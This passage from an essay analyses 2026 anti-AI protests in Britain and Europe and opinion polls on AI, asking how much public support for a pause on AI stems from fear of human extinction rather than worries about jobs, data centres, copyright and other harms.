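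So the walkout's main demand was close to PauseAI's, and a nurse or climate campaigner could support it without believing that AI might kill everyone. According to KQED, Irreplaceable aims to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", which doesn't favour any one source of anger. That breadth helped Irreplaceable find partners, but it also makes the walkout weak evidence of how many people wanted a freeze because they feared extinction.

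The December march in London was further from PauseAI's cause. The organisers' invitation did not mention extinction, though placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us" could refer to it. Pull The Plug complained of stolen copyright, pressure on public services and harm to women, racialised people and trans people. The charity Green Christian supported the march partly because of AI's "psycho-spiritual" effects and thought decisions about AI should not be left to governments and technology companies alone. Afterwards, according to Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, marchers could discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI, which suits people who want a say over the technology better than people who want it to stop.

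The largest of the four crowds marched for the most local cause. Writing for Friends of the Earth Scotland, one of the groups behind the campaign, Stanners (2026) counted more than 6,000 people in Edinburgh in *Thousands march to stop AI data centres*. Developers had proposed more than 20 AI data centres in Scotland, and 20 local campaigns sent people to the march. Over 80 organisations supported it, including trade unions and anti-poverty charities.

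Scotland has about 4.5 million adults, so roughly one in 750 marched, if nearly all the marchers lived there. PauseAI's march a week later drew 1,000 people, or one in 55,000 British adults. Most of Britain is a long way from Downing Street, so that comparison is unfair to PauseAI. But even if all its marchers lived in London, which has about 7 million adults, only one in 7,000 adults there took part, about a ninth of the Scottish rate.

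Much of the gap in turnout may arise because people can see a building site and a planning committee can refuse permission for it, while nobody can say where superintelligence will arrive and no British official can stop it alone. The ninefold gap therefore need not reflect how much Scots care about electricity compared with survival. It does suggest that many people will protest about AI when they have a nearby target and an organisation they already trust, both of which PauseAI has lacked for most of its existence.

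There were similar campaigns outside Scotland. *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (Hale, 2026) described campaigners coming together across the continent that month. In June, IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) had reported that artists and activists were organising over copyright, jobs and creative control. These complaints had nothing to do with the AI safety field's quiet norms. People didn't need the field's permission to object to data centres, and campaigns against them grew once there were data centres to oppose.

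### How much of this is demand for a pause?

Polls show a similar mixture of worries. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important that their government keeps AI under human control, and about as many want the government to protect workers. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in Britain worry about AI's economic effects, and six in ten expect it to destroy more jobs than it creates. Someone who holds all these views might express support for a pause in a poll mainly because they fear losing their job.

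Support also depends heavily on how a proposal is worded. In the survey that ITIF reported, a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more British adults opposed than supported. Yet 60 percent supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in both YouGov polls, and 73 percent supported halting the quick development of superintelligence in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025). The public seems much keener to stop a future machine than to stop research in general. That is encouraging for PauseAI, whose treaty would leave narrow systems alone. But the treaty would also stop training at roughly GPT-4's level, and these polls don't show majority support for that.

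A PauseAI volunteer who runs welcome meetings for new members describes the same mixture among strangers. The volunteer expects anyone who hands out the group's flyers to find that almost everybody dislikes AI, and estimates that a quarter to a half of people are open to the idea of AI causing human extinction or have already heard of it. Most of the rest don't argue, but pay much more attention when the conversation turns to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. This is a campaigner's impression, but it is more believable because it counts against the campaigner's own message.

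Many people also act on their dislike of AI without joining a campaign. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42 percent of respondents deliberately limited their AI use, largely because of privacy and security. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* nevertheless found that half of Britons use it every week. Neither habit reveals much about people's views on extinction risk, since avoiding AI in everyday tasks doesn't make superintelligence less likely.

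The unmet-demand argument is therefore much more convincing for action on AI in general than for a pause over extinction risk. Pollsters could separate the two by telling half of their respondents that a proposed pause would do nothing for jobs or the environment, telling the other half that it would do nothing about extinction, and comparing how far support fell in each half. March organisers could gather some evidence more easily, since Pull the Plug's sign-up form already asked people to choose a bloc and could have included one for people afraid that AI would kill them.
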